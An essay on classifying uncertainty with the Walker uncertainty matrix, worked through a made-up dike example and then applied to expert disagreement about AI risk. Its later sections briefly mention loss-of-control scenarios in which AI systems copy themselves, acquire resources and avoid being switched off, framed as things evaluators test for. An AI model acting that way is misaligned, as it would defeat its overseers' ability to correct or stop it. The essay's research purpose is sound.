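# Classifying uncertainty about AI risk when there is no agreed risk model

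## What does it mean to locate an uncertainty?

An uncertainty typology sorts uncertainties into kinds, so that analysts can report each kind and handle it in its own way. Policy analysts and risk assessors have produced many typologies, including the influential uncertainty matrix, which Warren Walker and six co-authors published in 2003. An analyst who uses the matrix records three things about each uncertainty, beginning with its location, which is the part of a model in which it appears. The location is usually easy to identify in a forecast of flood damage, but it is often hard to identify for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), because experts dispute which model applies, or whether any does.

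People sort uncertainties mostly for practical reasons. In *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), Walker, Harremoës and colleagues complained that analysts used different terms for the same kind of uncertainty and the same term for different kinds, so outsiders could not easily tell what a study had done. They hoped a shared vocabulary would help analysts talk to one another and to policymakers, and help a team decide early on whether to spend its money on better data, better parameter estimates or a better model. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, gathered about 370 publications and found that methods of risk assessment still differ widely in how they define and represent uncertainty.

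A planning failure at Schiphol, the main Dutch airport, shows what can go wrong when analysts look for uncertainty in the wrong place. *Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking* (Walker and Marchau, 2003) describes the case. In 1995 the Dutch Parliament capped the airport at 44 million passengers a year, which was supposed to leave room for growth until at least 2015. The figure came from a model that tied passenger numbers to the country's gross domestic product (GDP). Because the forecasters knew they could not predict GDP, they ran the model under three growth scenarios, and the cap was based on the highest. GDP then grew roughly as in the lowest scenario, yet passenger numbers exceeded even the highest forecast. The airline KLM had turned Schiphol into a hub, and the share of transfer passengers rose from 27% in 1990 to 43% in 1998. An alliance with an American airline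 and the European Union's liberalisation of air travel brought in more passengers. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty in GDP, but the error was in the model's link between GDP and passenger numbers, which no range of GDP figures could have revealed.

### The five locations

Walker and colleagues use the word "model" for any representation of a system's parts and the cause-and-effect relations among them, whether it is a diagram of boxes and lines or a computer program. They distinguish five locations in a model where uncertainty can occur.

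Context means where analysts draw the system's boundary and how they frame the problem. A team that gets the context wrong answers the wrong question, even if its calculations are correct.

The next location is the model itself, where there are two kinds of uncertainty. Model structure uncertainty is doubt about which variables belong in the model and how they relate. Several formulations may be plausible, or none may be adequate. Model technical uncertainty comes from implementing the model on a computer. It covers software bugs, typing errors in the code and hardware faults, such as the flaw in an early Pentium processor that made some calculations wrong.

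Inputs come from outside the boundary. They include data that describe the current system, such as a land-use map, and the external forces that change it, only some of which policymakers control.

Parameters are constants inside the model, which analysts hold fixed within a given context and scenario. Some are exact, like π, and others have been measured so well that nobody doubts them, like the acceleration of gravity at a particular place. The uncertain parameters are those that analysts choose from experience or calibrate by adjusting them until the model reproduces past data. Calibration links uncertainty about parameters to uncertainty about the model's structure. A simple model with few parameters may fit past data badly, which makes its structure the main source of uncertainty. Adding detail may improve the fit, but if there is too little data to determine the extra parameters, the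 result can become less certain.

Outcome uncertainty is the accumulated effect of the other four kinds on the result the decision-maker cares about. It is the gap between the model's value for that result and the true value. Strictly, then, only the other four describe places where uncertainty enters a model.

The locations overlap more than the list suggests, so two competent analysts could assign the same uncertainty to different ones. Walker and colleagues define context by the boundary of the system, but they also include that boundary under structure uncertainty. They also allow a scenario to be a different model, different input data, or both.

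### Level, nature and the matrix

The level of an uncertainty is its depth, on a scale from determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything precisely, to total ignorance, where "we do not even know that we do not know". Statistical uncertainty is any uncertainty that analysts can describe adequately in statistical terms, such as measurement error. Scenario uncertainty is deeper. Analysts can describe a range of possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how probable each one is. In recognised ignorance, which is deeper still, they know that they do not know the mechanisms, and they have only a weak basis even for scenarios. More research may resolve some of this ignorance, and Walker and colleagues call the part it cannot resolve indeterminacy.

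The distinction between statistical and scenario uncertainty matters most in practice, and a study of flood risk in New Orleans includes both kinds. Wong and Keller (2017), in *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections*, combined three courses of future warming, three assumptions about rapid ice loss in Antarctica and two about storm surges to make 18 scenarios. They calculated a probability distribution for flooding in 2065 within each scenario, but gave the scenarios themselves no probabilities because they saw no sound way to do so. They reported the 18 distributions separately.

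Walker and colleagues point out that anyone who reports only the statistical level of uncertainty, such as an error bar, implicitly assumes that the relations in the model are roughly right and that past data resemble the circumstances to which the model will apply. Where either assumption fails, the deeper uncertainty deserves the attention.

The nature of an uncertainty is the reason it exists. Epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge, and research may reduce it. Variability uncertainty comes from variation in the thing itself. For example, variability prevents someone from predicting the next toss of a fair coin, even if they know that the chance of heads is one half. If the coin is bent, the chance of heads is also unknown, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

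The matrix combines the three dimensions. Each row is a location. Three columns stand for the levels an analyst can usefully report (statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance), and two more stand for the natures. The two ends of the scale of levels have no column, because determinism is never attained and nobody can list what no one has thought of. One location can have entries in several columns. A completed matrix does not rank its entries by importance, and deep ignorance about a minor component may hardly matter. To find out what matters, analysts need a further step such as sensitivity analysis, in which they vary each element and see how the result changes. Wong and Keller did this for New Orleans and found that the parameter that affected the result most was the one governing how fast extreme storm surges become rarer as they get higher, which they had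 36 full years of tide records to estimate.

Analysts have altered the scheme freely, including Walker, its first author. His farewell lecture, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), listed the locations as external forces, the system model, its outcomes and the weights that people attach to those outcomes, although the 2003 paper had deliberately set aside how policymakers value results. *Uncertainty Terminology* (Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues, 2011) describes a series of variants and a 2010 revision that kept the three dimensions but redefined the levels by whether an analyst can list the possibilities, rank them or give them probabilities. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*, on estimates of how much ill health the environment causes, cuts the locations to structure, parameters and input data, and adds disagreement over values as a further nature of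 uncertainty. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), on systems that join software to physical machinery, still takes most of its definitions of location from the original list.

### A dike, with invented numbers

Walker and colleagues left the application of their matrix to later work, and the definitions are easier to grasp with a case at hand. Suppose that a town lies behind a river dike, and the province wants to know the expected yearly damage from flooding, meaning the average loss per year over a very long run of years. All the numbers for this town are invented. Its analysts write down a simple model:

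expected yearly damage = yearly chance of a flood × value of the houses × depth of the water × share of the value lost per metre of water

The houses are worth €3 billion in all. The river rises over the dike once in 500 years on average. The water then stands two metres deep, and each metre destroys 10% of a house's value. One flood therefore costs €600 million, and the expected yearly damage is €600 million divided by 500, or €1.2 million.

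Each location now receives one uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the result when that element alone changes.

| Location | Uncertainty (invented) | Level | Nature | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Does the province also care about business losses, worth half as much as the damage to houses? | Scenario | Epistemic | €1.2 or €1.8 million |
| Model structure | Can water also seep under the dike and breach it, with a yearly chance of up to 1 in 500? | Scenario | Epistemic | €1.2 to €2.4 million |
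| Model, technical | Does the program contain a mistake, such as a skipped postcode with 5% of the house value? | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic | €1.14 million instead of €1.2 million |
| Inputs | Yearly chance that the river tops the dike: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250 | Statistical | Both | €0.6 to €2.4 million |
| Parameters | Share of value lost per metre: 5% to 15% | Statistical | Epistemic | €0.6 to €1.8 million |
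| Outcome | All of these together, once the analysts have repaired the program | Mixed | Both | €0.3 to €8.1 million |

The uncertainty in the input row has two natures. The river's height varies from year to year, which the yearly chance expresses, and a short record leaves the chance itself uncertain. More years of measurement would reduce the uncertainty about the chance but not the variation in the river's height.

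The bottom row shows how the uncertainties accumulate. At the low end, the river tops the dike once in 1,000 years, each metre of water destroys 5% of the value, seepage never causes a breach, and only houses count. A flood then does €300 million of damage, so the expected damage is €0.3 million a year. At the high end, the river tops the dike once in 250 years and seepage adds a yearly chance of 1 in 500, for a combined chance of about 3 in 500. Each metre destroys 15% of the value, so a flood does €900 million of damage to houses, or an expected €5.4 million a year. Business losses raise that to €8.1 million. The combined range spans a factor of 27, though no single row above it spans more than a factor of four.

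That range assumes that everything errs in the same direction at once, which is unlikely. For the inputs and parameters, the analysts can do better with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values at random from their probability distributions, runs the model thousands of times and records how often each result occurs. They cannot do the same for the first two rows without inventing probabilities for what the province wants to know and for how the dike fails. A more informative report gives separate ranges for those cases: €0.3 to €3.6 million a year if only houses count and only overtopping matters, and €1.35 to €8.1 million if business losses count and seepage adds its full 1 in 500. The classification is useful here because a single range would have hidden from the province that part of the spread depends on its own choice.

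Estimates for real dikes have a similar spread. de Moel, Bouwer and Aerts (2014), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity of flood risk calculations for a dike ring*, ran a Monte Carlo analysis for an area on the south bank of the river Meuse, where the dike might breach in thirteen places. The 90% range of their estimates of expected yearly damage ran from about one-eighth of the median to 4.5 times the median. Much of the spread came from the curves that relate water depth to damage and from the probability of a flood, the counterparts of the parameter and input rows above. That spread came from a single chain of models, and different models of the same flood can also disagree widely. Wagenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty in flood damage estimates*, cite a comparison of seven damage models with the recorded losses, in which the highest figure was 5 times the lowest for a German flood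 and 10 times for a British one. The seepage row also has a real counterpart. Wong and Keller counted only overtopping in New Orleans, and warned that the true chance of failure is probably higher than their estimates, since levees can also fail through seepage or collapsing slopes.

### Risk models and AI systems

The dike calculation is a small risk model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard, the source of the risk, to a harm. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. In the town's scenario, high water comes over the dike, floods the streets two metres deep and ruins houses. The estimates are a likelihood of 1 in 500 and a severity of €600 million. An estimate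 need not be a precise number; the British government's National Risk Register places threats in broad bands of likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues insist on both tasks because estimates made without scenarios leave out possible paths to harm, and decision-makers need estimates to weigh one risk against another.

In AI, the word "model" can cause confusion because engineers usually use it for the trained program itself, such as the language model behind a chatbot. That program has its own inputs (the user's text), parameters (billions of numerical weights) and structure (the design of the network), but none of these is a location in the Walker matrix. It is clearer to call the trained program an "AI system" and keep "model" for the representation of a risk that analysts build. The AI system is then part of what the analysts are trying to represent, as the river is in the model of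 the dike.

The distinction also applies to test results. Developers often measure what an AI system can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software. Touzet and colleagues classify such a capability score as an input to a risk model, not an output, much as a river gauge reading is an input to an estimate of flood damage. To estimate risk from the score, analysts still have to work out who would misuse the system, against which targets, and how that misuse would lead to harm. Most of the published estimation attempts that Touzet and colleagues found did little more than measure capabilities, so they gave decision-makers too little information about how likely harm was and how large it would be.

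## Why does the location question presuppose a model?

The town's analysts wrote down one short formula before they classified anything, and every row of their table refers to it. Without the formula, nobody could say whether the share of a house's value lost per metre of water is a parameter, because a parameter is a constant in some model. Walker and colleagues head their discussion of location "identified by the logic of the model formulation" and warn that the description of the locations will vary with the system model. Krayer von Krauss, one of the seven authors, adds in *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (2006) that a cost-benefit analysis has different locations from an environmental impact assessment. Walker and Marchau introduced the matrix by remarking that any typology of uncertainty depends on its context, in this case model-based decision support. It is less clear what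 sort of model is enough and who has to accept it.

Krayer von Krauss explains location with a map. A fifteenth-century European cartographer would have drawn Europe fairly well, and probably also the parts of Asia that traded with it. America would have been badly wrong, if it appeared at all, so we can identify it as the most uncertain part of the map. But we can do that only because we have a better map. The cartographer could have pointed to a coastline he had drawn from rumour, but not to a continent missing from his map.

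### Existence, agreement and adequacy

The location question can presuppose three things about a model. *Existence* means someone has made the model explicit, so that it has parts to point to. *Agreement* means the people whose answers are being compared accept the same model. *Adequacy* means the model resembles the real system closely enough for its parts to correspond to something in that system.

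An analyst who tags the uncertainties in her own work only needs the model to exist. If she writes that she took the 10% loss per metre from a handful of past floods, she has described her model truthfully, even if the model is poor. Walker and colleagues also recommend using the matrix while a team is still framing the problem and building its model. At that stage, the matrix serves as a list of questions, and a planned model is enough.

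She needs adequacy once she uses the entries to decide which research to pay for. The forecasters at Schiphol could have improved their estimate of the link between GDP and passenger numbers by collecting more years of data, but once KLM had turned the airport into a hub, there was no stable link to estimate. They could still have calculated the best-fitting value for any given period, but that value would have changed with the airline's strategy, and Parliament would have learned very little about 2015 from a narrow error bar around it.

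A good record does not show that a model is adequate either. Walker recalls Alan Greenspan's testimony during the 2008 financial crisis. Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, said he had found a flaw in the model he believed described how the world works, after 40 years or more of evidence that it worked exceptionally well.

A panel that compares experts needs agreement, and experience with the matrix suggests that even a carefully prepared panel can run into trouble. Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004), in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, questioned experts about herbicide-tolerant genetically modified oilseed crops, which might give rise to "super weeds". Krayer von Krauss's thesis adds a second case, on the silencing of genes inserted into plants. In both cases he covered the model's locations and structure before the level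 and nature of the uncertainty. He tested the answers for consistency and concluded that the experts had not used the concepts consistently.

*Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined”* (2006), by Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues, who developed the matrix, notes that it was hard to tell whether the experts in the oilseed case disagreed or merely read the terms differently. It proposes asking experts to justify their answers. Two experts could also agree on the facts and the terms, yet give different locations because they have different models in mind. Asking for reasons would help here too, since an expert who explains her answer has to reveal some of her model. Stricter definitions would help less. *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* (2010) adapted an existing framework to make the uncertainty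 analyses of different model studies easier to compare, but such rules only help people classify the parts of a model they already have.

| Use of the matrix | Existence | Agreement | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team lists questions before it builds a model | A planned model is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| An analyst tags her own work | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A reviewer looks for gaps in someone else's model | Needed | Not needed | The reviewer tests it |
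| A team decides which research to pay for | Needed | Needed within the team | Needed |
| A panel compares experts' answers | Needed | Needed | Needed if anyone acts on the result |

### Location as a relation

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Write a model M as a boundary B, a set of variables V, a function f that connects them, inputs x that come from outside the boundary, and parameters θ that stay constant. The outcome is

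y = f(x, θ).

In the dike model, x includes the yearly chance that the river tops the dike, θ includes the share of value lost per metre of water, and y is the expected yearly damage. An uncertainty u, stated as a question in ordinary words, has a location L(u, M). The location is "parameter" if u concerns a value in θ, "input" if it concerns x, "structure" if it concerns V or f, and "context" if it concerns B or the choice of y. Doubt about the program that computes f is technical uncertainty, and the total error in y is outcome uncertainty. Because these categories all refer to parts of the model M, u has no location until a model is specified.

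The three models below all concern the same invented town. The province is considering raising the dike so that the river would top it once in 1,000 years instead of once in 500. It does not know how much people will build behind the dike over the next twenty years. As before, a flood destroys 20% of the houses' total value, which is now €3 billion.

A planner takes the amount of future building from the municipality's housing plan, which includes another €1 billion of houses whether or not the province raises the dike. An economist thinks a higher dike will attract builders, and expects €3 billion of new houses if the province raises it and €1 billion if it does not. An engineer models only the river and the dike, and the outcome she estimates is the yearly chance of a flood.

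| Model | Where is the uncertainty about future building? | Effect of raising the dike |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's | Input | Expected yearly damage falls from €1.6 million to €0.8 million |
| Economist's | Structure: does building depend on the dike? | Expected yearly damage falls from €1.6 million to €1.2 million |
| Engineer's | Outside the boundary | Yearly chance of a flood falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 |

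All three would ask the same question about future building, and each would locate it correctly in their own model. The engineer might list it under context if someone persuaded her that houses belong in the analysis. Otherwise it has no place in her matrix.

The finer divisions also depend on the model, including the one between inputs that policymakers control and inputs they do not. In the planner's model, the dike has no effect on building, but in the economist's, the province influences building whenever it changes the dike. Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006) make a more technical version of this point in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, a critical comment on the matrix. They argue that controllability is a property of a model and its inputs together.

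Analysts can also change an uncertainty's location by rewriting the formula. The town's table put seepage under structure because the original model had no term for it. If the analysts now write the yearly chance of a flood as p + q, where p is the chance of overtopping and q the chance of a breach through seepage, someone who doesn't believe seepage could cause a breach sets q to zero. The same doubt is now about a number. Walker and colleagues similarly let an analyst treat a seasonal pattern as part of the structure or as a separate input function.

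The same trick works for any two written-out models with the same outcome. A larger model can contain both, with a switch k that selects the first when k is 1 and the second when k is 2. The dispute over which model applies then becomes a dispute over the value of k. This is a general solution for some purposes, but attaching probabilities to k amounts to averaging over models, which has its own difficulties. The trick also requires both sides to have written down a function, to be predicting the same thing, and to accept that the list of models is complete enough. In the town, it would join the planner's model to the economist's, but not to the engineer's, which has a different outcome.

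The notation also separates two kinds of dispute. In a within-model disagreement, people accept the same boundary, variables and function but differ over a value in x or θ. In a between-model disagreement, they differ over the boundary, variables or function, or over whether a proposed model applies. A reader cannot identify the kind of dispute from the labels alone. Two experts may agree on the facts even though one tags a question "input" and the other tags it "structure". Experts who both tag it "parameter" may be thinking of different parameters in different models.

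Even people who share a model have to be careful when interpreting a location. Norton and colleagues credit the matrix with specifying where uncertainty lies, but object that in non-linear systems it may be impossible to separate the effect of uncertain inputs from that of uncertain parameters or structure. The original dike formula shows how this happens. If the yearly chance of overtopping doubles, expected yearly damage rises by €1.2 million. If the share of value lost rises from 10% to 15% instead, damage rises by €0.6 million. If both happen, it rises by €2.4 million, which is €0.6 million more than the sum of the two separate increases. The extra €0.6 million comes from the multiplication in f, so it can't be assigned to the input row or the parameter row alone.

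### Can a broader idea of a model rescue the question?

Walker and colleagues could reply that their requirement for a model is easy to meet. A box-and-line diagram is enough, and its lines may stand for anything from established facts to beliefs. PBL's *Uncertainty location*, part of the Dutch environmental assessment agency's guidance on uncertainty, also includes mental models. On that reading, almost anyone with an opinion about how the town might flood has a model.

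If diagrams and mental models count as models, however, some rows of the matrix no longer apply. Suppose the dike model is drawn as three boxes (high water, flood and damage) joined by arrows. The diagram has a boundary and variables, but it does not specify f, so it has no numerical parameters and no program that could contain a bug. In the formula, doubt about whether one variable affects another concerns structure, and doubt about how strongly it does so usually concerns parameters, but in the diagram both are doubts about an arrow. A mental model has even fewer definite parts, because its owner may not have decided what it includes until somebody asks. Agreement is also harder to establish when everyone has a private model.

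One could instead choose a model so general that everybody accepts it. Walker and colleagues mention a widespread one, in which risk is a function of probability and consequence. The town's engineer would accept it, and so would a geologist who thinks she is wrong about seepage. But their whole disagreement would then fall under "probability", together with overtopping and every other way a dike can fail. In general, the more people a model suits, the less they are likely to learn from locating an uncertainty in it.

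Uncertainty can also be located in a study instead of a model. PBL's categories include context, data, models and outcomes, so a study based only on a survey could still have entries for its data. This is useful to the team that carried out the study but helps little when two studies disagree. PBL points out that choices about context also affect which data analysts consider relevant, which models they choose and which outcomes interest them, so two teams with different ideas of the problem could fill in the same headings with material that cannot be compared.

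In the 2006 exchange, Norton and colleagues complained that the matrix omits uncertainty that arises before there is a model, for instance when someone translates a goal into a decision criterion and then into something measurable. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues replied that anyone who turns a qualitative description into a quantitative model assumes that the two are equivalent, and that doubt about this assumption belongs under model structure. The reply is fair for a finished model. A reviewer can ask whether expected damage to houses captures what the province meant by safety, and enter her doubt in the structure row. But she can only do this after the translation, because until then there is no model structure to question.

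The definition of structure uncertainty offers a more direct reply, because it explicitly covers the case where none of the proposed models is adequate. The matrix therefore does have a cell for a dispute over which model applies. What the cell tells a reader is another matter. Consider two entries that the town's analysts could make there:

- Water may seep under the dike, with a yearly chance of up to 1 in 500.
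- Experts dispute which model of the dike applies.

A reader can put the figure from the seepage entry into the formula, find that seepage could double the expected damage, and order a soil survey. From the other entry, she learns that no range of parameter values will capture the problem. The planners at Schiphol could have used that warning, but the entry contains little more than the word "disputed". To make it more useful, the analysts would have to list the rival models, what each predicts, and what evidence would count against each, and the matrix has no columns for these.

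Modellers may also have emptied that cell before anyone sees it. i2Insights' *Uncertainty in participatory modeling* (2016) describes a community that can see its population ageing but does not know how this will affect the number of family homes it needs. According to i2Insights, modellers typically think they must resolve doubt about how variables affect one another before they can use a model. If a team resolves it by choosing one structure and reports only on that model, the rejected structures may never reach the matrix.

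The context row is probably more informative. Walker and colleagues accept that people may not agree on a single definition of a problem, and want analysts to include reasonable alternative framings. Krayer von Krauss describes some stakeholders who want an assessment to cover all of a project's environmental effects, and others who are satisfied if it covers the effects on certain endangered species. With separate rows, a reader can tell whether people disagree about the question (context), in which case she should go to whoever sets it, or about how the system works (structure), in which case she needs evidence. This is more useful than the label "disputed", but only where analysts keep the rows apart, and the original definitions put the system's boundary in both. Analysts also have to decide whose boundary to start from. Future building, for example, is a possible omission in the engineer's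 matrix but part of the mechanism in the economist's.

### Do level and nature need a model too?

Classifying an uncertainty by level depends less on having a model than classifying it by location does. Krayer von Krauss summarizes the levels by whether people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, a test that doesn't refer to a model's functions or parameters.

Some of his cases show how much one can say about uncertainty without a model. Farmers began adding low doses of antibiotics to animal feed in the 1940s, and scientists later feared that resistant bacteria would make the drugs useless for treating people. They could describe that outcome but not say how quickly or widely it would occur, so this is a case of scenario uncertainty. When British vets diagnosed the first cases of mad cow disease in 1986, nobody could even list the possible consequences. Scientists discovered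 about a decade later that people could catch a form of it. A minister in 1986 would have learned something important from the label "recognised ignorance", even if nobody had drawn a diagram.

Statistical claims can also rest on a model that assumes very little. In the early 1970s, Walker worked on a study of New York's fire department that used alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of the alarms at each street box in the Bronx would be for building fires. The prediction was under 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another on the same street, about three blocks away. In 1970 the two boxes had about the same number of alarms, but the first had no building fires and the second had 25. The predictions didn't require an explanation of why buildings burn, but they relied on the pattern of alarms staying the same from year to year. Walker notes that they would have worked badly if it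 hadn't.

Classifying the nature of an uncertainty requires a detailed model only in some cases. We can see without one that a better rain gauge, in Krayer von Krauss's example, would reduce measurement errors but not the variation in rainfall from year to year. In other cases the answer depends on how finely someone models the system. Next Tuesday's rain is random variation in a model of yearly averages, but a weather forecaster will treat part of it as a gap in her knowledge. Walker and colleagues concede that the distinction is often a matter of convenience and judgement, and that it depends on the problem and the current state of knowledge.

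Classifying uncertainty by level works poorly when people disagree and are all confident. Suppose the town's engineer has studied the dike's clay core and is sure water cannot seep through, so she puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 500, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. The geologist has found a layer of sand underneath and is equally sure it will let water through. He puts the chance at 1 in 50, with a range from 1 in 80 to 1 in 30. The two ranges do not overlap, and the expected yearly damage to the existing houses is €1.2 million on her estimate and €12 million on his. Yet both report statistical uncertainty, the shallowest level in the matrix. If an official copies their answers into it, the risks will look well understood even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

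She could overrule them and write "recognised ignorance", but both experts would object that they know the mechanism. At least one of them is wrong, but being wrong is different from recognising that one does not know. Norton and colleagues raise a related objection to the whole scale, which runs from certainty to ignorance as if both were degrees of confidence, although a person can be certain and mistaken. "Scenario uncertainty" fits the official's position better, since she has two possible answers and no probabilities for them. It still misdescribes the experts, neither of whom thinks the mechanism is poorly understood.

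*Uncertainty Geometry* reports a distinction by Brugnach and colleagues (2008) that fits the case more closely, between knowing "too little" and knowing "too differently". The engineer and the geologist know too differently. In his 2011 lecture, Walker quotes a definition by Lempert and colleagues (2003) that covers both conditions. Under that definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know which models are appropriate or the parties to a decision cannot agree on them. A reader who sees only the term "deep uncertainty" cannot tell whether nobody can explain how the dike might fail or two people have explained it in incompatible ways. She would fund basic research in the first case, and in the second she might start by asking the engineer and the geologist to look at the same soil samples.

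## Do experts on AI risk share a model of it?

The town's engineer and geologist differ about the yearly chance of a flood by a factor of ten. Experts on AI risk can differ by a factor of more than 150. In a 2023 study, the median member of one group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median member of another at 0.12%. People could differ this much because they put different values into the same model, use different models, or distrust such models altogether. The evidence suggests a mixture of these explanations that varies with the risk. Specialists in AI-assisted cyberattack share a catalogue of the steps an attacker takes, but there is no agreed list of steps for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it.

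### What risk modellers agree on

The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling from developers of the most advanced AI systems, but does not define the term. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Their finding is a synthesis rather than a count of votes, based on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, and on their own later analysis. People who attend such a workshop probably think risk modelling is worthwhile, so AI experts in general may agree even less.

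Jackson and colleagues describe a general consensus among experts that, for many questions, a model should break the path from hazard to harm into connected parts, such as a chain of events or a set of interacting factors. Participants also expected the field to need several models instead of one. The town's flood formula would meet the requirement for connected parts, but so would a formula with entirely different variables. Experts still disagree about how finely to divide the path, and nobody has an objective test of how many scenarios are enough.

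Experts also don't agree on a formalism, the kind of diagram or mathematics used to write a model down. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forward to the possible results. A Bayesian network connects variables with arrows and specifies how the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk, and they warn that when groups model the same scenario in different formalisms, comparing the results becomes an additional problem.

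People can disagree about which formalism to use without having a between-model disagreement. The town's engineer could draw her flood as a fault tree or an event tree without changing her mind about how dikes fail. But some formalisms cannot express some beliefs. A standard Bayesian network has no loops, so an analyst who thinks attackers and defenders keep responding to each other cannot draw that directly. If she uses the network anyway, readers may wrongly conclude that she believes there is no such feedback.

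Risk modelling was easier to start in older industries such as nuclear power. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Its analysts could specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not possible for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. Touzet and colleagues add that developers fit these systems to data rather than assembling them from parts that people designed, so they have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic. AI risk modellers therefore lack an equivalent of the plant drawings that give nuclear engineers much of the structure of a risk model.

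Cybersecurity comes closest to having shared parts for a risk model. Its analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques based on real attacks, and one of the two published approaches to modelling AI-assisted cyberattack takes its steps from it. Two teams using the catalogue can therefore be sure they mean the same step, even if they disagree about how much AI helps with it. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for harmful manipulation, loss of control, or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If two people write "the system escapes control", one may mean that it copies itself to other computers, and the other that its owners gradually stop checking its decisions. They may then give different probabilities without disagreeing.

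Jackson and colleagues say that, for catastrophic AI risks in general, experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. Most analysts convey this uncertainty by telling a story or exploring several scenarios, without giving probabilities. In the Walker matrix, such a risk would need entries under both structure and parameters. The parameter entries would make sense only to a reader who knew which structure they belonged to.

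In other fields, researchers can settle many disputes about models by checking them against outcomes, as insurers do when they compare a model of flood risk with flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a set task. Researchers can use such a trial to correct a number in a model of cyberattack, but not to find out whether the modellers chose the right attack. It is much less clear what the equivalent trial would be for loss of control.

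### Two groups of forecasters

The study behind the figures of 20% and 0.12% followed an earlier attempt to bring experts closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic about threats to humanity, especially the long-run threat from AI. The two groups discussed them for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The blogger Scott Alexander later suggested that many of the participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before.

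The tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, then ran another study, on AI risk alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk, all domain experts. Staff at the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion a year.

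The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

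The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. The most promising question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that the most advanced systems can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning whether evaluators had found the three abilities would narrow the disagreement in each pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic's would barely move, leaving them about 30 percentage points apart. If evaluators did not find them, the concerned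 participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. After weighting the two cases by how likely the pair thought they were, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. Most of that reduction came from the concerned participant becoming less worried if a few years passed without evaluators finding the abilities.

The other 95% need not be between-model disagreement, because people who share a model may also learn little from a few years of evidence. Suppose two of the town's analysts both write the yearly chance of a flood as p + q and disagree only about q, so that one gets 1 in 500 and the other 1 in 50. The chance of seven years without a flood is 98.6% on the first figure and 86.8% on the second. Seven years without a flood would therefore bring their estimates only a little closer, even though they use the same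 formula. Answers to several questions together might also narrow the gap between the forecasters more than any single answer could, but the study did not measure how the questions were related.

A better sign that the groups have different models is that they found different questions informative. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that in many cases further research into one group's uncertainties would not persuade the other. They also asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. If not, one concerned participant would move from 30% to 33.8%, but one sceptic would remain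 at 0.0000001% whether or not the researchers halved their estimates. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people who share a model but put different values into it can also find different questions informative.

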